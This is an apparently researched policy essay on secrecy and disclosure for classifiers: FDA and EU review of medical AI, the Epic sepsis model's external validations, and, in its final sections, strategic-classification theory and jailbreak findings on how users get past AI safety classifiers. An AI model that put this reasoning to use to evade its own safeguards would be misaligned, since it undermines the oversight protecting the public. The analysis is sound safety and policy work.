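Once a device is on sale, its maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that it may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same applies to a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. The maker must report some urgent problems within five working days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Clinicians and patients may report voluntarily.

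The FDA puts these reports in a public database called MAUDE after removing names and trade secrets, and it publishes recalls separately. The public can therefore see much of the raw information that the agency sees. But a problem is reported only if somebody notices it and suspects the device. If IDx-DR clears a patient who has retinopathy, the clinic may not find out for years. When the patient's sight gets worse, the doctor may attribute it to the diabetes. The miss may also not look like a malfunction, since the software is labeled as missing about one sick patient in eight.

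Regular monitoring would catch more of these errors. The draft guidance recommends that companies plan how to collect data from real use, look for falling performance and correct it. King & Spalding notes that the FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for a 510(k), but can require one for a De Novo device or as part of premarket approval. So for many AI devices, the FDA may not see another systematic measurement of sensitivity after the original application.

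### Private inspectors in Europe

In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices hire a notified body instead of applying to a central agency for approval. A notified body is usually a private company that a national government has authorized to inspect devices. It audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical documentation, which contains the intended purpose, the design, the risk analysis, the test results and an evaluation of the clinical evidence. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

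Software that helps with diagnosis usually falls into class IIa, the lower of two middle classes. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could lead to serious harm or surgery, and to class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. The notified body examines the file of every class III product. For the middle classes, it mostly examines a sample of the maker's files, so it may certify a diagnostic program based largely on the company's quality system and files on similar products.

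The class also determines what the public can read. Makers of class III and implantable devices must write a summary of safety and clinical performance, which covers the intended purpose, clinical evidence, remaining risks and alternative treatments. The notified body checks the summary before publication. Most diagnostic AI is in class IIa or IIb and needs no summary. (Laboratory tests come under a separate regulation, which requires a similar summary for their two highest classes.) Clinicians who use a class IIa product have its instructions, but the public may find little beyond a register entry. Europe has no equivalent of the American 510(k) summary for these devices, though the American summary is often thin.

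The register is EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. After years of delay, the four of its six modules that cover companies, devices, certificates and the work of market inspectors became compulsory on 28 May 2026, with extra time for older products. The modules for serious incident reports and clinical studies were not yet compulsory then, so Europe still lacked a public counterpart to MAUDE. EU law also requires everyone involved in applying the device rules to protect trade secrets, unless disclosure is in the public interest. The American ban on revealing trade secrets has no such general exception.

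The EU's AI Act will add duties for makers of high-risk AI medical devices, meaning those that a notified body must assess. These include most diagnostic software. The maker will have to check the quality of its training data and design the device to keep logs automatically and allow human oversight. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The notified body is meant to check all this along with the rest of the file. The act's public database of high-risk systems doesn't cover medical devices, so most of the new information will go to inspectors and users.

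These duties don't apply to devices yet. Under the original act, they would have started in August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and lawmakers agreed amendments in 2026 that moved the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. It could then write AI requirements into device law instead.

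### A label for hospital software, and its removal

Many American hospitals also use predictive tools that the FDA never reviews. Their electronic record systems may calculate the risk that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or be readmitted after discharge. Some of these tools don't legally count as medical devices, and in January 2026 the FDA exempted more kinds of decision support from its device rules, MedTech Dive reported.

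Another part of the government had a disclosure rule for such tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and hospitals need certified ones to take part in some Medicare programmes. A rule that ONC (2024) adopted required vendors, from January 2025, to show users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supplied with a certified system. According to Nonalgorithmic, these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, the data it learned from, its known risks, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Vendors also had to carry out risk management.

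Under this rule, the vendor gave the facts about a sepsis score to the hospital, which could decide for itself whether the score was good enough. No official made that judgment, as one would in FDA review. The 31 items did not include the source code or the model's weights, so a vendor could comply and still keep its algorithm secret.

ONC then proposed to drop the requirement as part of a wider plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). In the final rule of October 2026, ONC removed only 14 of the criteria, but it still abolished the source attributes and the risk-management duties. Vendors also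 no longer have to keep such information up to date (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the labels' main readers were the hospital committees that buy software and check its safety.

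The commenters have the stronger argument. A committee choosing between two sepsis alerts needs a validation report, even if a nurse has no time to study one, and needs it again later to check whether the tool performs as the vendor promised. The appeal to the FDA is also weak for tools the agency doesn't regulate. Nonalgorithmic notes that the only federal protection left for those tools is the rule against discrimination. The commentary advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update, which will be easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital with one possible vendor.

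## How well has the medical system worked?

Researchers judging the FDA's record on AI devices can read the public summaries, look for published trials and count recalls, but they can't see the applications that the agency's reviewers read. Some have drawn stronger conclusions than the public material supports.

### What the public summaries contain

The public summary of an AI device averages 11 pages, while the full application often runs to hundreds. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 1,227 summaries of devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and 2025. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. The share that mentioned prospective testing, in which the company collects new cases for the study instead of using stored ones, stayed at about 10%. The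 model's answers on these two points matched those of human readers 86% to 97% of the time, so the trends are more reliable than the exact figures.

Most summaries leave out the information readers need to judge accuracy. For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023.

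| Item | Summaries that report it |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 22.0% |
| Results for separate groups of patients | 8.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 6.2% |
| Demographic make-up of the participants | 4.5% |

Some of these gaps have an innocent explanation. Software that sharpens a scan or measures an organ doesn't sort patients into sick and healthy, so it may have no sensitivity to report. This doesn't explain the gaps in the last row, since any company that tests on patients can say who they were.

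Reporting has improved in some areas. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 15.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorized in 2024 gave race or ethnicity, but fewer than a fifth gave full figures for sensitivity and specificity. Lin and colleagues found that bias assessments appeared in 2.5% of summaries before 2021 and 19.3% afterwards, while the share that included safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

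Europe is harder to study, because it has no dedicated public list of AI devices and the evidence behind a CE mark is confidential. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) looked for answers to 55 questions about each of 14 class IIb radiology products, using the makers' websites, scientific papers and the EUDAMED register. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The largest gaps included information about training data and the limits on safe use.

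Published papers don't supply the missing information either. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reports that in 2020, only 36 of 100 European radiology AI products had any peer-reviewed evidence. Only 18 of those 36 had shown even a potential effect on care, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023).

American companies can sell veterinary software without premarket approval, so it offers a rough comparison. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (2026) found that 36.8% of companies selling veterinary imaging AI reported specific accuracy figures. That is no worse than the 24% of FDA summaries that give a sensitivity, although the audit counted companies rather than summaries and looked at different documents. Premarket review may produce better evidence, but it doesn't seem to get companies to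 publish much of it unless a rule requires them to.

### How many devices had a clinical test?

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered clinical trial. Twelve of those had posted results, and three had measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. In radiology, which accounts for most of the devices, 3 of 1,059 had a registered trial.

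The method makes these counts low. The researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any that weren't linked. If about 10% of devices had prospective testing, as Li and colleagues estimate, that would be well over 100 devices. The definition of a patient outcome also excludes studies of accuracy, so a trial like the one for IDx-DR wouldn't count among the three. Whether an eye test should have to show that it saves sight, or only that it detects disease, is a separate question from whether anyone tested the software properly.

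*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) used a looser definition and found more. Of 903 devices, 505 (55.9%) had a summary that reported a clinical performance study. Another 218 summaries (24.1%) stated that no such study had been done, and the remaining 180 gave no information either way. Half of the 505 gave no study design. Only 53 described a prospective study, 12 of them randomized. Results by sex were available for 28.7% of the 505, and results by age for 23.2%.

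The 218 devices are the best public evidence that the FDA accepts thin testing, because their makers said something about testing instead of leaving it out. Even so, a summary can mislead readers about what the company did. In *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, Carey reports the views of Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, two Dana-Farber Cancer Institute researchers who have helped develop FDA-cleared devices. They suspect that nearly all makers of AI that takes measurements from medical images have tested it on clinical data, "even if this testing is not reported in the associated Summary". As developers, they know what the FDA asks for in practice, though they also have some interest in defending it.

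### What recalls can tell

Companies have recalled 43 of 903 AI medical devices, or about one in twenty, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% for those without one. A recall can mean a software fix as well as a withdrawal from the market.

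Most of this threefold difference disappears once the researchers allow for other features of the devices, so it is weaker evidence for clinical testing than it first appears. For one typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, they estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without. For devices whose summaries don't say whether there was a study, the estimated hazard of recall is 1.39 times as high as for devices with a study. The uncertainty range is 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still treat missing information as a risk factor, because they had decided to count anything with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk.

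Hardware probably explains part of the raw difference. Products that combine software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link, with the odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. The analysis adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for hardware. More troublingly, it found that about 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general, which suggests that the review misses faults that ordinary use soon exposes.

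Li and colleagues looked at adverse-event reports instead. Devices whose summaries mentioned clinical testing had less than half the rate of first reports. The rate was more than six times as high when the older device a company had used for comparison had been recalled. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the reports are uneven. In one case, the manufacturer had filed an event as an injury, but four expert readers agreed that it was a death.

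Few of these problems concern a classifier's accuracy. Lin and colleagues list 40 recalled devices, including one with a probe handle that could crack and two with grease that could leave marks on head scans. They give low sensitivity as the example problem in only one entry.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented failure of a secret medical classifier, Epic Systems' sepsis model, happened outside the FDA's review. Epic sells electronic record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score crosses a threshold. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s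 Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The model was proprietary, but Epic gave customers a fact sheet that listed the model's "area under the curve" as 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Hospitals could turn on the model even though no regulator had checked that claim. Epic supplied it as part of the record system, and in 2016 Congress had excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, provided that clinicians can review the basis of its advice. A score from a secret formula probably doesn't meet this condition. The FDA said in 2022 guidance that software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device, but hospitals had already been using the model for years.

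Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system and a customer for the model, tested it on its own patients. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). The model's area under the curve was 0.63.

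At the threshold examined, the sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Sepsis occurred in about 2,500 of the hospital stays, so the model missed roughly 1,700 cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

Epic replied that a hospital could choose a threshold that catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. It also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Those patients made up about 7% of the sepsis cases. The model flagged some 6,900 hospital stays, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. A hospital might accept that ratio for a disease as deadly as sepsis, but it would want to know it before buying the model.

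Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure comes from how each group defined sepsis. Epic identified cases by hospital billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One of the Michigan researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to doctors (Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 2021). Singh called for more oversight of clinical software and for open models that hospitals can test and turn off.

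The model's measured accuracy also depended on when it made its predictions. The original model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation of 77,000 patients. The model looked accurate when the researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then clinicians could learn little from an alert. For all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the area under the curve was 0.62, but this included some made after clinicians had begun tests or treatment. When those were excluded, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin flip.

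Other hospitals got results close to the 0.63 of the first Michigan study. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies at 11 sites and got 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. They also found that Epic's index for predicting patient deterioration scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported, but its index for end-of-life care scored 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic had reported. A hospital couldn't have told from Epic's documents which figures external tests would confirm.

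Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, adopting a more common definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 and the original 0.65 to 0.84. This time Epic's own figure, 0.83 to 0.86, agreed with the independent one.

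False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. The 60% figure overstates how many cases the model catches, because the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available and the model could give a reliable score. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, sensitivity there drops to about 42%.

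### Weak evidence, hidden evidence and change after sale

Critics of the medical system often mix up three complaints: companies show the FDA weak evidence, good evidence never reaches the public, and a device's performance changes after it goes on sale. Each needs a different remedy. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, a preprint, warns that people infer poor testing from what may only be poor reporting.

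The studies of public summaries firmly establish that outsiders can't judge most devices. But those studies can't show how much good evidence the FDA holds, and Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that missing public evidence doesn't necessarily mean deficient oversight. To find out what the FDA holds, somebody would have to compare a sample of full applications with their summaries, but the applications are confidential.

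The complaint about weak evidence has some independent support. The 510(k) route doesn't generally require a prospective study, and the share of devices with one has hardly changed in 30 years. Diab and Lotter defend the FDA against the harsher criticisms, but even they would require prospective studies for software that interprets images without a radiologist. They would also no longer allow measurement software to be tested only on artificial data.

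Much less is known about how a model's accuracy changes after sale. Recalls don't measure this, since a model can lose accuracy without any apparent fault. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the news site STAT in which the predictive value of Epic's algorithm fell significantly over time. The Michigan result shows how a model performed on new patients and under a stricter definition of disease. The same result could have occurred on the model's first day in the hospital, so it is not an example of such a decline.

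Detecting a decline therefore falls largely to hospitals, and many don't check for one. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites one survey in which 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed the accuracy of their AI tools, and another in which 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI had assessed it. Smaller shares had assessed their tools for bias.

### The case for confidential review

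Defenders of the system argue that a regulator who promises confidentiality can demand data that no company would publish. Diab and Lotter's account supports this. In their experience, the FDA expects test data from several clinics that played no part in training the model, and from patients like those the device is meant for. The public summary may mention neither. But this is a reason to keep the application confidential, not to leave the device's sensitivity out of the summary.

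The Epic case weakens the argument that labels are enough because they already reach the people who need the information. Hospitals had the fact sheet, but its figure described a different task from the one their doctors cared about. A reviewer with the power to ask questions might have objected to the use of billing codes before the first sale. The case therefore counts at least as much against disclosure to customers without review as it does against secrecy. More detail might not have helped either. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) offer the hypothesis, still to be tested, that a summary can contain a lot of technical detail and still give readers little basis for judging whether a device is fair.

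The hardest argument to answer is that public information may not change what clinicians and hospitals do. The government made a similar point when it abolished the labels for hospital software because clinicians rarely opened them. The Epic history gives mixed, indirect evidence on this. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic had released a better version. At that time, 95 organizations with a total of 731 hospitals used the new one.

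STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026) reports that doctors tuned out the old sepsis alerts or hospitals turned them off. They may have been reacting to their own experience with false alarms rather than to anything they had read. Epic responded most clearly, by changing the definition of sepsis that the researchers had criticized. Published criticism probably contributed to that change, though Epic may have had other reasons. It is unknown whether any of this helped patients, because the 2026 evaluation measured accuracy and not deaths.

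### What holds for any secret classifier

An evaluator can measure an algorithm's accuracy without seeing the algorithm. The Michigan researchers needed the model's scores and an independent record of which patients had sepsis. Their hospital had both, and it didn't depend on Epic to choose the cases. Access to the formula could have revealed the antibiotic input, but measuring the model's sensitivity required outcome records.

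Measured accuracy also depends on what the evaluator counts as a correct flag. In the 2026 evaluation, 13% of the patients whom the new sepsis model flagged at Michigan had sepsis at some point in their stay. About 2% of the model's individual scores above the same threshold there came within four hours of sepsis onset. A buyer would need to know the definition and the time limit to make much use of either figure.

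A threshold that works in one place may fail in another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, even though each hospital had already adapted the model to its own patients. A developer can't fix this by publishing the threshold. Someone has to measure the classifier's errors again wherever it runs, because reports of harm reveal few of the cases it misses.

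## Does publishing information about a classifier help people to get round it?

A safety classifier checks text that users write or prompt a model to write, and some of those users want it to fail. Patients with diabetes, by contrast, have no reason to fool an eye test and can't change the blood vessels in their retinas, so medical regulators can publish a test's sensitivity, intended use and limitations without worrying that patients will exploit them. Whether AI companies can disclose as much as the makers of medical software depends on how much each fact would help users evade the classifier.

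### The case for secrecy

Police forces, tax agencies and banks have long argued that people will "game the system" if they learn how it works. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects examples of this argument before criticizing it. The US tax agency uses a scoring formula to choose which returns to audit, and keeps the formula and the scores secret. If taxpayers knew which returns attracted audits, those whose returns didn't could cheat with less risk. Card companies hide their methods of detecting fraud and often change them so that thieves can't adapt. The FBI has resisted discussing its phone-tracking equipment in court because suspects might develop countermeasures.

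The argument for secrecy is strongest for an automated system with determined opponents. An algorithm returns the same result for the same input until somebody changes it, whereas a judge who notices that every defendant has started wearing a suit may stop giving suits any weight. An AI company also uses the same classifier for very many people, so a trick that works for one user may work for all of them until the company notices. The company has to stop every serious attempt because an attacker needs only one success. The company also can't take back a detail once it has published it.

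Imperfect secrecy can still be useful. If it forces an attacker to make 500 attempts instead of five, the company has many more chances to notice the account and ban it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers generally assume that attackers know how a cipher works. In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, has to stay secret. Cryptographers now routinely publish their designs and let other experts try to break them before anyone relies on them. A company that applied Kerckhoffs's principle to a safety classifier would build it assuming that attackers know the design.

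The principle fits a learned classifier imperfectly, because the classifier has no separate key. Someone who knows a cipher's design still has to find the right key among an enormous number of possibilities, whereas a classifier's weights are enough to compute its score for any text. The weights are also harder to replace than a key, because the company has to retrain the model, and the new version may make many of the same mistakes if it is trained on similar data.

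A classifier makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. Publishing its design may help people find those mistakes faster, though it doesn't create them.

A classifier's threshold is a little like a cryptographic key, since a company can change it quickly, but it has only a narrow range of useful values. Choosing at random from several rules is closer to using a key. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulated people who pool the results of past decisions to work out the rule behind them. With one fixed rule, the system's accuracy fell within 100 pooled results to what it would have been if the rule were public. When the system chose at random from several rules, people couldn't tell which one they would face, even if they knew the whole set. This would protect a chatbot less well, because a user can often submit the same request again and get a new random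 choice.

Kerckhoffs warned against depending on a secret that opponents can discover, and his warning still applies. Hardt and colleagues, who helped found the study of gaming in machine learning, wrote in 2016 that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". Information leaks, and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) quotes this remark and gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring system whose secret algorithm campaigners tried to reconstruct using data they collected from the public.

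### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues showed that keeping a classifier secret can even make it less accurate. Their work belongs to strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory about people who change their data to get the decision they want. In the standard model, a lender chooses a rule for approving loans. Each applicant makes the easiest change that they think will get them approved, as long as the loan is worth the effort. The lender expects this and sets a stricter rule than it would if applicants didn't change their data.

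The lender can predict these reactions only if it knows what applicants believe. If it publishes its rule, *f*, they respond to *f*. If it hides the rule, they respond to their own estimate of it, *f̂*. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the difference between the two error rates:

price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

If a lender publishes its rule, applicants can respond to the rule itself. Otherwise, they respond to their estimate of it. If the lender's error rate is higher when applicants respond to their estimate, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

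Suppose a lender's applicants are qualified if they score 50 or more, and any applicant can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming better qualified. If the lender sets the cutoff at 60 and publishes it, everyone who starts with 50 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so exactly the qualified applicants pass.

Now suppose the lender hides the cutoff and people guess that it is 55. Those scoring 50 to 54 raise their scores to 55 and stop. Those scoring 55 to 59 think they already pass and do nothing. Both groups fail, although everyone in them is qualified. With 1,000 applicants, ten at each score from 0 to 99, the lender makes 100 mistakes and the price of opacity is 10 percentage points.

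The table compares this with other guesses, and with a lender that sets its cutoff at 50 because it hasn't allowed for gaming.

| Actual cutoff | What people believe | Who passes | Mistakes among 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 (published) | Everyone with 50 or more | None |
| 60 | 55 | Everyone with 60 or more | 100 qualified people fail |
| 60 | 65 | Everyone with 55 or more | 50 qualified people fail |
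| 50 | 50 (published) | Everyone with 40 or more | 100 unqualified people pass |
| 50 | 45 | Everyone with 50 or more | None |

In the last two rows, the price of opacity is minus 10 points, so secrecy helps. This is because the lender chose its rule as if nobody would react to it.

Hiding a classifier's rule can increase or reduce its errors, depending on which people get a different result. Ghalme and colleagues proved that everyone in this group would pass under the published rule but fails under the hidden one. Secrecy therefore adds errors if most of them are qualified and removes errors if most are not. It must add errors if the group's share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

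Secrecy can make a classifier less accurate even when people guess its rule well. People who change their data do just enough to pass the rule they expect, so a slight underestimate can leave many of them just short of the real one. In one simulation, secrecy still added about 30 percentage points to the error rate after each person had seen 100 past decisions, although their estimates of the rule were nearly right by then.

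The researchers also used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They calculated how applicants would change six details, such as the amount they asked for, to get a better result. Secrecy reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 when they had seen 4,096. It hurt people with few connections on the site most, because they had fewer results to learn from. The applications were real, but the reactions were simulated, and accuracy was measured against the website's own risk score, not whether the person repaid. The study is good evidence that secrecy can have these effects, but weaker evidence of how much real applicants lose.

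Other models also suggest that disclosure can help the firm that uses a classifier. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm benefits from publishing its algorithm. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who can't see the current rule and rely on past ones, as students do when they look up last year's admission scores. In the worst case, this can multiply the number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly people forget old rules. If γ is 0.9, that means about ten times as many mistakes. Users of a safety classifier that its company often adjusts could also rely on outdated rules. Biologists who learned in June to avoid a subject with Claude Fable 5 may have kept avoiding it after Anthropic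 relaxed the rules in August.

### Telling people part of the rule

A company can also publish part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and people who score at least 1.9 are qualified. People will raise their score by up to 1 if they are sure it will let them pass. If the company has to publish its cutoff, it does best to set it at 2. Everyone who started above 1 then passes, and only 55% of decisions are right.

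Suppose instead that the cutoff is 2, but people think it is probably 1.8, with a 10% chance that it is 2, and the company confirms only that it is one of the two. Most people who make an effort stop at 1.8, because going on to 2 raises their chance of passing by only 10 percentage points. That is worth the effort only for people already within 0.1 of 2. Those people are the qualified ones, so every decision is right. But the example depends on users holding a false belief that happens to help the company, and a real company can't count on that.

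Cohen and colleagues also proved a more general result for cases where people differ along a single scale and the company's cutoff is no lower than the true standard. In these cases, saying nothing about the cutoff never lets more unqualified people pass than publishing it does, but publishing it leads to the fewest failures among qualified people. An unqualified person who passes corresponds to a harmful request that a safety classifier misses, though the paper calls this a false positive because passing is the positive result. The theory therefore gives some support for secrecy when a company cares much more about missing a weapons request than about blocking a student.

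In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) considered a regulator that requires a company to disclose part of its rule. The company publishes several possible rules and privately picks one. An employer might announce, for example, that its interview will test either problem solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates have to prepare for both, which is easiest for those who are already good at them. In one simulation, accuracy was 88.4% when the company published its exact rule, 94.5% when it named two possible rules and 99.2% when it named three. The researchers found that partial disclosure is usually best.

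They also examined a company that publishes everything except its exact cutoff, giving only a range. This has the same effect as making it harder for people to change their data. It discourages some of them, but it can't raise the highest accuracy the company could achieve.

### Why the theory says less about attackers

These models describe loan applicants and job candidates better than they describe someone who wants help with a weapon. In the simplest models, each person responds once to what they believe, whereas an attacker can try again after every failure. In the example with the hidden cutoff of 60, someone who could reapply freely would soon find it. Secrecy would then mostly harm honest people who apply once and accept the result.

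In these models, people can also change their data only by a limited amount. The cutoff of 60 works because nobody can add more than 10 points. If some unqualified people could add 40, no cutoff would separate them from the qualified ones. A request to a chatbot can take practically any form, and the company doesn't know how much effort an attacker will put in. Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would make no mistakes once everyone had responded to it, but nobody has such a rule for harmful text.

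Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people are cautious and change their data only if the change satisfies every possible rule. This makes sense for a candidate who has one interview, but an attacker who loses almost nothing by failing can try changes that might not work.

The price of opacity also counts every mistake equally, whereas a company might accept hundreds of blocked homework questions to stop one request that would help someone make a biological weapon. The theory refutes the claim that hiding a rule always makes it more accurate, but it doesn't show that a company can safely publish its rule to people who will keep trying to get round it.

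### How safeguards have held up against experts

Government attempts to get past the safeguards of commercial AI systems show roughly how much protection those safeguards give. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also says that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the institute's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

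Several hours is a serious obstacle for a casual user but not for a skilled group with a strong motive. The institute also found that protection varied between models, so the 40-fold figure doesn't describe the whole industry. The bug bounty for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers suggests that the newest systems may be harder to defeat.

These results are poor evidence that secrecy itself protects a classifier. The difference between the two models is probably due to better safeguards. Companies normally keep the weights and thresholds of their product classifiers secret, and if both developers did so, secrecy can't explain the difference. The failures also show that experts can defeat safeguards whose details the public can't see. But the institute sometimes receives confidential information from companies, so its results don't show how long an outsider would have taken.

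### When disclosure makes gaming possible

Cofone and Strandburg, two law professors who turned their argument into a proposed legal test in 2026, ask what a particular disclosure would let people do. They point out that decision-makers usually rely on proxies, which are things they can measure in place of the thing they care about. An employer can't observe how well a candidate will work next year, so it looks at grades or experience. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure can't seriously increase harmful gaming unless it meets four conditions:

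1. The proxy is weak, meaning that it is only loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. The change is worth its cost, including the cost of any other changes needed to make it work.
4. The change improves the result without making the person more deserving of it.

Suppose an algorithm looks for drug smugglers among people who buy plane tickets with cash at the last minute. A smuggler who learns this could pay by card two weeks ahead. That meets the second condition, but perhaps not the third, because smugglers may need to travel at short notice and avoid leaving records. If a borrower learns that lenders value prompt repayment and starts paying on time, the fourth condition isn't met, because the borrower has become a better risk.

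Cofone and Strandburg conclude that companies and governments exaggerate the danger of gaming, but much of their reasoning doesn't apply to safety classifiers. Lenders and parole boards can get their data from third parties, and people can't easily change their past jobs or arrests, whereas a chatbot user can change every word of a request with almost no effort. They also argue that an algorithm that combines many features in complicated ways is hard to game, and that a company can often publish the list of features without saying how it combines them. They say that decision-makers rarely use deep learning models that process raw data for the individual decisions they discuss, and acknowledge that such partial disclosure isn't always possible for these models, which include most safety classifiers that read text.

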